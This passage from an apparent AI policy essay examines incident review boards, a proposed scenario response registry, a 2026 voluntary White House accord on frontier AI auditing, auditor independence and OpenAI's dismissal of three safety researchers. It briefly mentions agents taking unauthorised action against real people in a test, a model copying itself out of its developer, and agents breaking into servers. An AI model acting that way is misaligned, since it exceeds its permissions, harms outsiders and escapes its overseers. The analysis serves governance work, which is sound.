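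The board could also have compared the case with others. During a cyber test at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Both incidents began in tests, so they may share a weakness in how testers isolate agents, which every developer would need to know about. Before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody made sure that operators heard about a similar failure at Davis-Besse. Passing on such warnings might be an accident board's most useful work.

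A committee that reviewed experiments in advance might have done more good, since it could have asked about containment. But it might still have approved the test, especially if it heard only from the executives who wanted to go faster. Researchers failed to report problems to the NIH, which suggests that such a committee should hear from staff directly.

Any of these boards would struggle to work quickly enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board took almost eight months to finish its Microsoft review, and frontier developers would release two or three models in that time. An AI board would need to publish early facts and urgent recommendations long before it is sure of the cause, as the NTSB does.

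### Deciding in advance what to do

A company's safety framework mostly covers what happens before any damage, and investigators work after it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that hardly anyone has planned for the period in between, when something has gone wrong and several organisations have to respond together. Developers' frameworks state what would make the company stop a release, but they have no agreed response to a case such as a model that copies itself out of the company and then fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

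Mengesha explains the gap with the same economics as the race models. Society as a whole benefits when a developer prepares for emergencies, but the developer pays for it. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what they can do later. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly where the danger point was.

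His proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent technical panel, whose membership rotates, writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. The plan covers what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
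3. The registry's staff compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts.
4. Everyone practises the plans in exercises, and the panel revises the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

Suppose that agents running on a model from Larkspur, the invented developer, break into another company's servers. Larkspur plans to shut the agents down once its cloud supplier confirms where they are running. The supplier plans to investigate a customer's account once a government agency asks. The agency plans to wait for a report from Larkspur. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave all three organizations waiting for one another, a problem that somebody comparing the plans on paper could find in an afternoon.

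The panel would have no power to stop a model. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts, and requiring companies to post a bond that they lose if a trigger is met and they do nothing. He thinks an imperfect registry soon would be better than a perfect one later, even without enforcement. That is reasonable for exchanging plans, which requires little of companies, but less convincing for plans that require a company to shut down a profitable product, because the company can file a good plan and then not follow it. Mengesha lists such empty compliance among the ways the registry could fail, along with badly chosen scenarios, false confidence and capture of the panel. Nobody has tried the registry yet.

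### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Each company promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would deal with the risks the monitoring uncovers, and an independent outside auditor would assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board would then review the reports.

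Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball, nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The text leaves open whether Congress should act later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other". In fact, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor it hires. The accord would be stronger if the companies did police each other, because rivals have the expertise to find faults in each other's work and a commercial reason to look.

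Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governance unanswered. He had harshly criticised the White House's secret control of releases that summer. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. NPR, which carried the agency's report, notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to.

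Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. The force coordinates federal AI policy and oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have.

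Clayton's experience is relevant, since he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the regulator of company auditors. But the force's declared purpose is to make the United States dominant in AI, so it also has to promote the technology. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. These are potential conflicts of interest, and there is no evidence yet of how the force's leaders will handle them.

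### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. The force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
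| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board check compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary. The last one is the weakest because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

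The dates are also in an awkward order. An auditor that starts on 31 December may have no standards to audit against for another month. The board committee could meet on the day the standards come into force, before the auditor has tested anything. Stan also notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone outside it checking any of its controls.

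Still, the deadlines make the accord easier to test than most voluntary promises. By February 2027, it should be clear whether each company has named an auditor and published a timetable. If one has not, the force's response will be the first real evidence of its strength.

Other laws may make some of these promises binding indirectly. If a company writes the audit into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the company breaks that promise. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do, can be sued for misleading investors about its safeguards. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Illinois also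 requires outside evaluation.

### What an auditor may see and publish

A financial auditor can check a company's claim about its cash by writing to the bank. An AI safety auditor has no such independent source, so it needs the developer's internal test results, training records, incident reports, and the model versions that only employees use. An auditor with access only to the public chatbot could learn little more than a customer.

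The announced terms of the accord give auditors no right to any of this, so each auditor's contract will have to settle it. The contract will also have to settle whether the reports are published, since they go to the company's board committee and the companies have not promised to send them to the government or the public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm for a month to examine everything, while another might ask a firm that helped design its controls whether three of them work. Desai's own company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but her examples are still sound.

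She recommends that auditors disclose their business ties beforehand, explain their methods and submit to independent checks of their quality. Each report should also state what the auditor did not examine. This last recommendation seems the most important for catastrophic risk. If an auditor confirms that a company's customer chatbot is well protected, a reader may not realise that nobody examined the model directing the company's research.

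Qualified people are also scarce. Technical evaluators know how models behave, and professional auditors know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but few people have both skills. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had already described a substantial gap between the demand for such experts and the supply. Desai mentions one early response from the profession, a new joint service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter.

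### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, the developer hires the auditor and can presumably hire a different one next year. An auditor that reports a serious problem therefore risks losing a client, and with only six companies in the accord, losing one matters. Boeing's authorised representatives were under similar pressure when they certified their own employer's aircraft.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory in the group an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later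 they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one important pollutant. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the fund, the random choice and the repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together.

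The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, proposes a system for AI close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that chose to join would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but could no longer reward a friendly auditor or replace a strict one.

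Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a smaller step, a common fund that pays assessors. To qualify, assessors would need good security and a record of finding flaws in AI systems. The fund would weaken the link between a developer's payment and a favourable report, and it could start without an act of Congress. But if developers still chose their own assessors, they could keep choosing lenient ones.

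The Gujarat results may not fully carry over to AI. Hundreds of factories took part, and anyone with the right equipment could repeat a measurement. In AI, the clearinghouse might have only a handful of qualified firms to assign, each hoping for other work from the same developers. There is also no agreed measure of safety to repeat. The clearinghouse could ask the government's testing centre to redo a random sample of an auditor's tests, which would at least catch invented or careless results.

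Joining the clearinghouse would be optional, so the least careful developer could stay out unless the government made membership a condition of federal contracts. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. It proposes leaving the technical judgement to private auditors supervised by the government. A president who controlled accreditation could still pressure an auditor, but a single official would find it harder to change the conclusions of several firms than those of one government laboratory.

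The six companies must hire their auditors before any clearinghouse could open, but they could agree now to let a neutral party choose the next ones and to publish the reason whenever they replace an auditor.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

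OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

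Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has good reason to control some information, because even a well-meant message about an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker if it is careless. But if the company alone decides afterwards which conversations with an evaluator were improper, its remaining staff have reason to answer an auditor's questions as briefly as they can, even if OpenAI was entirely justified in this case.

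California's whistleblower rules would not necessarily protect employees who talk to an auditor. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private auditor. Legislators could add auditors to the list, though they would first have to decide who counts as one. Until then, the contracts that the six companies sign in December could allow any employee to answer the auditor's questions through a secure channel, and require the board committee to approve any resulting discipline.
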